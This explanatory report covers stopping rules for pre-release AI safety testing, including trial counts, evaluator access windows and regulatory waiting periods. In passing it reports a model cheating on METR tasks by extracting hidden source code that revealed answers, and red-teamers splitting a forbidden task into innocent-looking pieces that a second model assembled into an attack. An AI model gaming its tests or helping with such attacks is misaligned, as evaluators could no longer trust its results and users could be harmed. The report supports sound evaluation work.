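# Stopping rules for deciding when pre-deployment AI evaluation is enough

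## What does a stopping rule for AI safety testing decide?

A stopping rule, fixed before testing starts, determines after each result whether to stop and with what verdict. In AI safety testing, the verdict is either to clear the model for release on the point tested or to hold it back. Testing continues until the results justify one or the other. Statisticians developed such rules for factory inspection and clinical trials long before anyone needed them for AI. AI developers need them because they test each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release, and such testing has no natural end.

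### A testing campaign in outline

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers most of the methods in use. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A program gives them to the model, and another model often grades the answers using experts' marking schemes. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail; the institute used specialists. Uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as internet search. The institute planned to run cheap automated tests first, then expensive human ones where the automated results were worrying.

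Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows the scale of testing. It covers seven areas, from weapons knowledge to the model's own welfare. Testers worked on several checkpoints (saved states of the model from different points in training), including one without safeguards. Biology experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. In a test of hacking ability, the model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and 245 succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similarly wide range, from health advice and jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) to deception, and includes evaluations by the British institute and by Apollo Research, another outside tester. That card came out on September 3, and by November 17 OpenAI had published its next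 one, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with another round of tests for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out that such outside testing depends on the developers' voluntary cooperation.

Testers can always try another wording or tool, or add another day of an expert's time. A low score on a dangerous task may only mean that elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can or will do, was weak. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones.

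Testing can also change the model being tested, because developers fix the problems it uncovers. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Testing had worked as intended, but the testers now had a new configuration and could only assume that the earlier results still applied to it. Because fixes like this create more to test, testers can't wait until nothing is left to test, and a tight release timetable often ends the process instead.

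### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chat model will give usable instructions for making a banned poison when the request is presented as fiction. Testers draw such requests at random from a large collection. A trial is one scored attempt to make the model show a given harmful behaviour or dangerous ability. Here, each trial consists of one request, the model's answer and a grader's verdict on that answer. The harm rate is the probability that a trial ends in the harmful outcome. The developer doesn't know this rate, so it runs trials to learn about it. It picks two values in advance, for which we use invented numbers. The unsafe rate, here 1 in 100, is a rate at which it must not release the model. The safe rate, here 1 in 1,000, is a lower rate that it considers acceptable.

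The stopping rule could then have testers give the model the requests one at a time. They would stop and hold the model back at the first harmful answer, or clear it after 300 harmless answers in a row. Clearance is the decision that testing has shown enough to permit release on this point only, so the model may still fail on another, such as hacking.

The rule can make two kinds of error. A false clearance occurs when the developer clears a model whose harm rate is at or above the unsafe rate. A model exactly at the unsafe rate has a 99% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A false hold occurs when the developer holds back an acceptable model. A model at the safe rate has about a 26% chance of being held back because it gives at least one harmful answer in 300 trials. Alpha and beta are the highest probabilities of false clearance and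 false hold that the developer will permit. If those limits are 5% and 10%, this rule meets the first but far exceeds the second. Cutting the run to 100 requests lowers the chance of a false hold to just under 10%, but raises the chance of a false clearance to 37%. To lower both, the developer needs more trials and a rule that tolerates a few harmful answers.

A model that fails once in 200 trials falls between the two rates, where either verdict is acceptable to the developer. Choosing the two rates is not a statistical question. The Frontier Model Forum gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is worrying enough to require more safeguards, and leaves that question to future work.

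The burden of proof matters as much as the numbers. Throughout, testers assume that the model's harm rate is at or above the unsafe rate, and they clear the model only if they find sufficient evidence against that assumption. If they instead assumed the model was safe until shown otherwise, doing less testing would make clearance easier. Ten trials would clear a model at the 1-in-100 rate about 90% of the time, because they would usually turn up no harm. Papers label the hypotheses differently. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses H0, which usually marks the hypothesis to be refuted, for acceptable risk. Alpha and beta can therefore swap meanings between papers. In what follows, alpha always refers to false clearance.

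Kaur points out that a harm rate depends as much on the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat and sampling method as on the model. Anthropic's figures show how large the effect can be. When a set of harmful requests went straight to Fable 5.1, the harm rate was 5.33%. It was 0.47% through the company's public chat site, which uses the same model weights but adds standing safety instructions. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use while going into procedural detail. A harm rate therefore means little without a stated model, test method and scoring rule.

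What counts as one trial needs the same care. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour. Even a fairly exact disclosure can leave the unit unclear. For an older model, Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate of harm per response is what matters to them, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it.

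### Finding a failure and finding none

One genuine harmful answer is enough to show that a model can fail in this way, but no number of harmless answers can rule that failure out. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average still has about a three in four chance of a clean run, meaning no harmful outcomes, over 300 trials. A model that fails once in 100,000 has the same chance of a clean run over 30,000. Running a hundred times as many trials therefore leaves the same doubt about a failure rate a hundred times lower.

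That asymmetry concerns whether a failure is possible. On how often it happens, clean trials can carry a good deal of weight. Kaur measures the weight by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. The calculation takes 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and a safe rate of half the unsafe rate. Converted into odds, the results look like this:

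| Unsafe rate | A clean run of 520 favours | Exactly one harmful answer in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the safe rate, 13.7 to 1 | the safe rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | the safe rate, 1.3 to 1 | the unsafe rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | the safe rate, 1.03 to 1 | the unsafe rate, 1.9 to 1 |

Kaur presents the top row as a case in which a clean run outweighs a single observed harm. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, and at 0.5% two or three, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safe rate, as Kaur later says. The clean run is stronger evidence for that rate, but it does not cancel a failure. The bottom row is more troubling for anyone worried about rare catastrophes, because there a clean run of this size provides almost no evidence.

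One reproduced success is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test run without a success is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Even after finding the ability, testers still need to know how likely the model is to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, since testers can infer little about when a system will attempt a task from the fact that it can complete it.

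### Three aims, three kinds of rule

Sometimes testers want a score with a small margin of error, perhaps to compare a model with its predecessors. The natural rule is then to keep testing until the margin is narrow enough, but the score may still be bad. Anthropic reported its score of 94.67% with a margin of 0.73 percentage points either way. Graders counted the answers to about one request in 19 as harmful, and the width of the margin has no bearing on whether that is too many.

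To clear a model, testers need good grounds to believe that its harm rate is below a limit. The rule in the poison example has this aim, so it doesn't need to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Ranking models takes more testing, so a benchmark big enough to clear a model can be far too small to rank it. By Kaur's figures, requiring 299 prompts without a harmful response keeps the chance of clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Detecting that one model fails half as often as another, at 0.5% against 1%, takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and even then the test misses the difference one time in five.

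Some limits are not rates, though. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could stand in for the scarce specialists whom a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not. Anthropic based this judgement on the whole body of evidence, including expert ratings and automated scores, and it is hard to see what number of trials could have triggered it.

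A search for unknown failures needs a different kind of stopping rule, based on what another day of searching would probably find. Trajectory Labs, an Anthropic contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from the model alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked innocent, and in four of those sessions a second, weaker model helped turn the pieces into a working attack. Dividing four by 6,500 would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the testers were looking for a new way past the safeguards and adapted their requests as they went. It is hard to judge what more searching would find, since a long stretch without findings may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas.

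### What a clean result needs before it can support release

Suppose the poison test ends after 300 harmless answers. Kaur names three conditions that such a result must meet before anyone can draw conclusions about the model in use: statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalization. Statistical sufficiency means enough trials to reliably tell a safe failure rate from an unsafe one. The number needed depends on how rare the failure is. This is the only one of the three conditions that a stopping rule can ensure by itself.

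Distributional validity means that the trials resemble real use. Suppose all 300 requests were in English, but a fifth of the disguised requests in real use come in other languages, and the model answers one in ten of those harmfully. The harm rate in use is then at least 2%, twice the unsafe rate, and no number of further English requests would reveal it. A clean run sets no upper limit on harm in use without some assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones.

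Kaur also tried to measure the gap by comparing AdvBench and a second public benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, whereas the benchmarks' designers meant to imitate attackers, which weakens the result as evidence against the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that benchmarks may also leave out the tools, users and permissions on which consequences depend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests of chemical and biological risk generally look at one AI tool at a time, while real work may involve several. It leaves open whether such tests understate or overstate the risk.

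Structural generalization means that the result extends beyond the items tested. A model may learn to refuse certain phrasings without learning to avoid the harm, and published attacks get past such refusals by putting the request in the past tense, another language, code or a role-play. Testing more requests with similar phrasings will not expose this. Testers can instead withhold whole families of attack from the developer and compare the model's results on these with its results on known attacks. Kaur wants developers to report the difference next to the main score. The comparison still assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

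## What ends pre-release testing today?

The developer's launch schedule usually determines when outside evaluators stop testing. The developer sets a launch date and gives evaluators access to the model some days or weeks before. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. That week reflects OpenAI's schedule, and we can't infer from it how many trials METR ran or how many it needed.

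### How long outside evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists what developers and evaluators had disclosed about testing windows up to April 2026. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors, but most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's own report.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
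|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
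| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

GPT-5 has the longest documented access window among the recent models. METR received access four weeks before release and tested for three of those weeks. The British institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its September 2025 launch and, by one account, had less than a week to evaluate it.

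OpenAI's early schedules were longer. It began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, though it didn't disclose how long each of them had access. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, though OpenAI launched the model on May 13. These examples may not reflect a trend, because miclchen could only list evaluations whose length somebody had disclosed, and those may not be typical.

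The evidence that launch schedules determine when testing ends is mostly circumstantial. In the passages miclchen quotes, no evaluator stops because the results have reached a level set in advance. Testing instead stops shortly before launch. METR finished testing o1-preview on September 9, 2024, and OpenAI released it on September 12. Six days of testing might have happened to be enough, but the people involved write as if time was short. METR said its work on o3 took "only three weeks", and Anthropic called the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

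An evaluation can also end without a usable measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

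METR considered none of these estimates robust. More trials of the same kind would not have helped much, because the estimates differed mainly in the scoring rule they used. METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. It published this conclusion on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI began a limited launch.

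METR's summary of the Sol evaluation describes the model versions METR received but not how many days it had access to them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and also omits the length of access.

### How developers decide they have seen enough

Developers have their models for much longer than outsiders do. OpenAI ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training, from early checkpoints to the model it launched. One set had more than 100 public hacking challenges. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge and scored it on what it could solve in 12 attempts. The model solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones.

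OpenAI compared these scores with those of earlier models and with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It judged GPT-4.5 to be below medium risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results across all areas and rated the model as medium risk overall.

OpenAI fixed a sample size of 16 attempts per challenge, but it didn't state how likely a wrong rating would be with that many attempts, or how high a likelihood it would accept. It reported 95% confidence intervals and warned that they can be too narrow when a model almost never or almost always succeeds. It calculated them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the attempts already made. If all 16 attempts at a task failed, every redrawn sample contains only failures, and the interval has zero width. Yet a model that succeeds one time in six would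 fail all 16 attempts about 5% of the time. The intervals are therefore least reliable for the near-zero scores that would make a model look safe.

OpenAI also called its results a lower bound on what the model could do, so someone had to judge how much elicitation was enough.

Developers still worded their release decisions imprecisely in mid-2026. OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and said its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Anthropic was more candid, concluding "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce weapons specialists. Neither statement comes with an error rate, a sample size or a stopping rule, so an outsider can't work out which results would have changed the decision. A single number may be unattainable for a question as broad as Anthropic's,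 but it is attainable for the refusal rates and hacking scores that inform such judgements.

### Official periods in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen, states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The words "appropriate" and "most" make 20 days a default, so a developer can argue that some risk or method needs less time. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, similarly states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

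METR had access to GPT-5 from July 10 to August 7, 2025, which is 20 working days and just reaches that figure. The British institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6. That alone doesn't put Anthropic at odds with the Code, because Anthropic's own staff could test the model for longer.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with these risks, also sets out something closer to a stopping rule. Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the whole process until they are. The developer sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria in a safety framework, and it must notify the EU's AI Office of that framework. The criteria could specify an unsafe rate and an alpha, or they could be described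 in words.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. Under it, companies voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Unlike Europe's 20-day minimum, the 30 days are a maximum, which protects the launch date. On the terms made public, a company that has waited 30 days has done what the government asked, even if the testers haven't finished.

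The administration put the details in a separate framework. A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but did not disclose its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, August 3). The administration had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and who had access to it. If the framework defines what evidence is sufficient, the public can't check the definition.

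The government can affect a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began the launch with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and had told the government who was taking part.

Congress could make review compulsory. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, none of them law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but without overly broad powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would include testing, auditing,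 and evaluators placed inside the companies.

When a voluntary review reaches its maximum length, the company can release the model. If approval were compulsory, the company could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied, and the regulator would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

### A minimum wait before internal use

All these periods concern public release, but developers use new models internally first. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, either because someone misuses the model or because it acts against its developer's intentions. Even a stored model is dangerous if thieves can copy its weights. Testing that starts shortly before public release comes too late to address these risks.

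*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 11, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal deployment. The developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an outside auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a set number of calendar days after that, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

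The legislature would set the number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The increase would allow for more capable models, whose problems take longer to show up, for instance in long tasks or when many copies work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let better training methods accumulate unused, which could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later.

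Several parts of the design are open to change. The wait could end when a condition is met instead of on a set date, and it could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or one sufficiently similar to the model that goes into use. The penalty for a developer that wrongly treats its model as exempt is still undecided. Deciding which models the rule covers looks like the hardest part. The rule applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, which takes a capability test to establish. If elicitation in that test is weak, the rule will miss a model it should cover.

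Anthropic has adopted a narrower version. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research on improving future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As Lotz describes it, the commitment does not cover other internal uses. The main aim is to slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development, and extra testing time is a by-product.

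Amodei has proposed an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by about four months, because research would continue with a previous model that was only slightly weaker. They doubt that the wait would buy the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Their estimate comes from a single forecasting model and concerns the pace of AI progress, and testers would get their 60 days whatever the effect on that pace.

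Others want to tie internal use to public release. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies are working with. That rule needs no time limit, since whatever evidence permits release also permits research use. But a company impatient to use a model in its research would have another reason to release it quickly, which would put pressure on the testers.

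### Counting days or counting evidence

With a fixed testing period, anyone who has the filing date and the hash can check that a developer waited, without arguing over scoring rules or what counts as a trial. A fixed period is also hard to cut short when a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company has to wait equally long, none gains an advantage by skimping on tests during that time. Some testing also takes weeks, especially when evaluators have to design new experiments.

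But the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much evidence the testing produced. A program could send a model the 300 poison requests from the earlier example in an afternoon. A period of twenty business days also doesn't adjust to the unsafe rate, although detecting a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about a thousand times as many trials as detecting a rate of 1 in 100. And if a rule requires only that the days pass, a developer could comply without running any tests.

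The alternative is to wait until a condition is met, which Anthropic also does. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company's misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful use, have to improve before the pause ends. This ties the wait to something that matters for safety, but without a figure for the required improvement, no one outside Anthropic can tell whether the company has met the condition or just stopped waiting.

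A rule could require both a minimum period and a stated amount of evidence before testing ends. For the poison test, that might mean at least 20 business days and 300 harmless answers in a row. Evaluators would then have time to improve the test, and a developer could not clear the model just because the period was over.

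## How many clean trials show that a harmful behaviour is rare?

The 300 harmless answers in the poison example come from the simplest stopping rule. Testers fix the number of trials in advance and clear the model only if every trial is harmless. The calculation assumes the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. A model with harm rate p then passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n.

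To keep the chance of false clearance at or below alpha, testers need enough trials that a model at the unsafe rate, p_u, would rarely get through them all:

(1 − p_u)^n ≤ alpha, and therefore n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p_u)

For an unsafe rate of 1% and an alpha of 5%, the division gives 298.07, so testers need 299 trials. If all 299 are clean, they can claim with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%.

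The same equation also gives the highest harm rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence after n clean trials, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so this limit is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommended it for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, the rule gives a limit of 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%.

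The usual formula for a margin of error is useless when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) found that clinical researchers who saw no adverse events commonly reported no confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that even when a test finds some failures, the formula is reliable only for benchmarks with thousands of items and fails on small, specialised ones.

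### Allowing for a few failures

A rule that demands a perfect record is hard on good models. Testers can instead permit one or two harmful outcomes and run more trials to compensate. For one permitted failure, they add the probability of exactly one harmful outcome, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), to the probability of none, and look for the smallest n at which the total is no more than 5% for a model at the unsafe rate. This is the exact binomial bound. It gives the following numbers of trials:

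| Unsafe rate | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

All the plans in a row protect equally well against false clearance. They differ in power, which is the chance that an acceptable model passes. For an unsafe rate of 1%, power depends on how far below that rate the model really is:

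| Plan | Model at 0.1% passes | Model at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 74% | 22% |
| 473 trials, up to one | 92% | 32% |
| 628 trials, up to two | 97% | 39% |
| 2,550 trials, up to 17 | almost always | 90% |

The developer in the poison example treated a rate of 0.1% as safe and wanted no more than 5% false clearances and 10% false holds. The 473-trial plan meets both limits. If the developer had treated 0.5% as safe, it would have needed more than five times as many trials, because a rate of 0.5% is much harder to distinguish from 1% than 0.1% is. The developer must choose the plan before testing starts, because running 299 trials and switching to the 473-trial plan after a failure would raise the chance of false clearance above 5%.

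With 298 trials or fewer, no result can support "below 1%" at this confidence, so even a model that never fails has no chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that this sort of problem affects published work. They treated the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test against a threshold, and applied it to data from published evaluations. Several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. (They also derived a sequential version of the test, which can need up to 40% fewer trials on average.)

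OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 16 attempts at each hacking challenge. If all 16 fail, the success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 17%. Sixteen attempts may be enough to compare models, but they can't show that a capability is absent if an attacker can try 50 times.

### How much weight a clean run carries

"95% confidence" means that a model with a harm rate of 1% or more would produce a clean run of 299 trials at most one time in 20, though people easily misread it as a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 1%. Suppose half the models that reach the 299-trial test have a harm rate of 1% and the other half 0.5%. About 5% of the first group and 22% of the second pass, so 18% of the models that pass have the unsafe 1% rate.

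The figure of 4.5 is the likelihood ratio, which Kaur uses to measure evidence. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds in favour of the safe rate, p_s, over the unsafe rate, p_u, by (1 − p_s)/(1 − p_u). For low rates, a clean run of n trials multiplies them by roughly e^(n(p_u − p_s)). The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the number of trials and the gap between the two rates. In the poison example, where the safe rate is a tenth of the unsafe one, 300 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 15 to 1 in favour of the safe rate.

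Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. At an unsafe rate of 1%, it takes 138 clean trials to double the odds in favour of safety, 458 to multiply them by ten and 915 to multiply them by a hundred. Each of these numbers grows about tenfold when the unsafe rate falls tenfold. The shift in odds a developer should demand depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

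Any limit on the number of trials implies a harm rate below which a clean run is nearly worthless. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the limit. A clean run of that length can't even double the odds that the model is safe when the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and it can't multiply them by ten when the rate is below about 1 in 22,000. Choosing a lower safe rate barely helps. Even a comparison with a model that never fails would only move the first threshold to about 1 in 144,000.

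Kaur calls this result an impossibility theorem, but it depends on the budget. A developer that can run three million automated trials can get past the boundary, though it may not be able to write three million requests that are different enough to count as independent, or score them accurately. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, and nobody has good figures for those rates.

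If the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, one harmful answer doubles the odds in favour of the unsafe rate, while each harmless answer shifts them towards the safe rate. The harmless answers barely offset the doubling when harm is very rare, but outweigh it when harm is common. At an unsafe rate of about 1 in 750 for 520 prompts, or 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts, a clean run favours the safe rate by about 1.4 to 1, and a run with one failure favours the unsafe rate by the same amount. Above that rate, a clean run is the stronger evidence, so a bigger benchmark extends this range to lower unsafe rates. At twice that rate, a run with one failure favours neither hypothesis, and at higher rates it favours the safe rate.

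A likelihood ratio shows how far to shift an opinion, but not what the initial opinion should be. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that this starting point matters a great deal when nothing has gone wrong. They use Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead started from the belief that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit was 0.11%.

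They also showed that no starting point is neutral. Several formulas that statisticians use to represent "no prior knowledge" gave upper limits ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero for the same 167 patients.

For a release decision, this is a reason against their recommendation. A developer could take the previous model's low harm rate as its starting point for the new one. In the dye example, the risk was already believed to be 95% likely to be below 0.75% before the first patient, so a test requiring 95% confidence that it was below 1% would have been passed without any data. But new models are sometimes worse than earlier ones. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested with biological filters off, refused far fewer requests for help in evading DNA screening than earlier models had.

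### Are public benchmarks big enough?

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements, considering only the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite and asked what a clean run on each would establish.

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep false clearance below 5% at a harm rate of 1%; XSTest has only 250. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the requirement rises to 2,995 prompts, and even the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, is too small. A model with that harm rate would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time and all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench does show that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174, and Kaur would like developers to publish that limit instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

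The suites do worse at comparing models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, AdvBench would detect the difference 23% of the time and SafetyBench 59%. At a harm rate of 8%, half the suites have adequate statistical power.

Some of these suites don't measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim. The audit shows how much a suite of a given size could prove if its questions did measure harm.

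### When prompts resemble one another

Benchmark designers often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra variation adds less information than a new request would.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between results in the same family of prompts. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family. For 12 families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. Under that model, a system with an average harm rate of 1% would show no harmful behaviour on any of the 300 prompts about 23% of the time, compared with 4.9% if the prompts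 were independent.

Writing more variations within each family helps little. With 100 prompts in each of the 12 families, 1,200 in all, the chance of false clearance is still above 6%. With 25 families of 25 prompts, 625 in all, it falls below 5%.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, very few prompts were flagged, but in one of those cases about half of the sampled responses went wrong. Outsiders rarely have the information to correct for this. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and no information on how strongly the trials were correlated.

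### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader misses one harmful answer in five and never raises a false alarm. A model with a harm rate of 1% then appears to have a rate of 0.8%. Its chance of completing 299 trials with no harm recorded is 0.992^299, or about 9%, nearly twice the permitted 5%. With this grader, 299 clean trials provide about as much evidence as 239 with a perfect grader. Testers need 373 trials to bring the chance back down to 5%.

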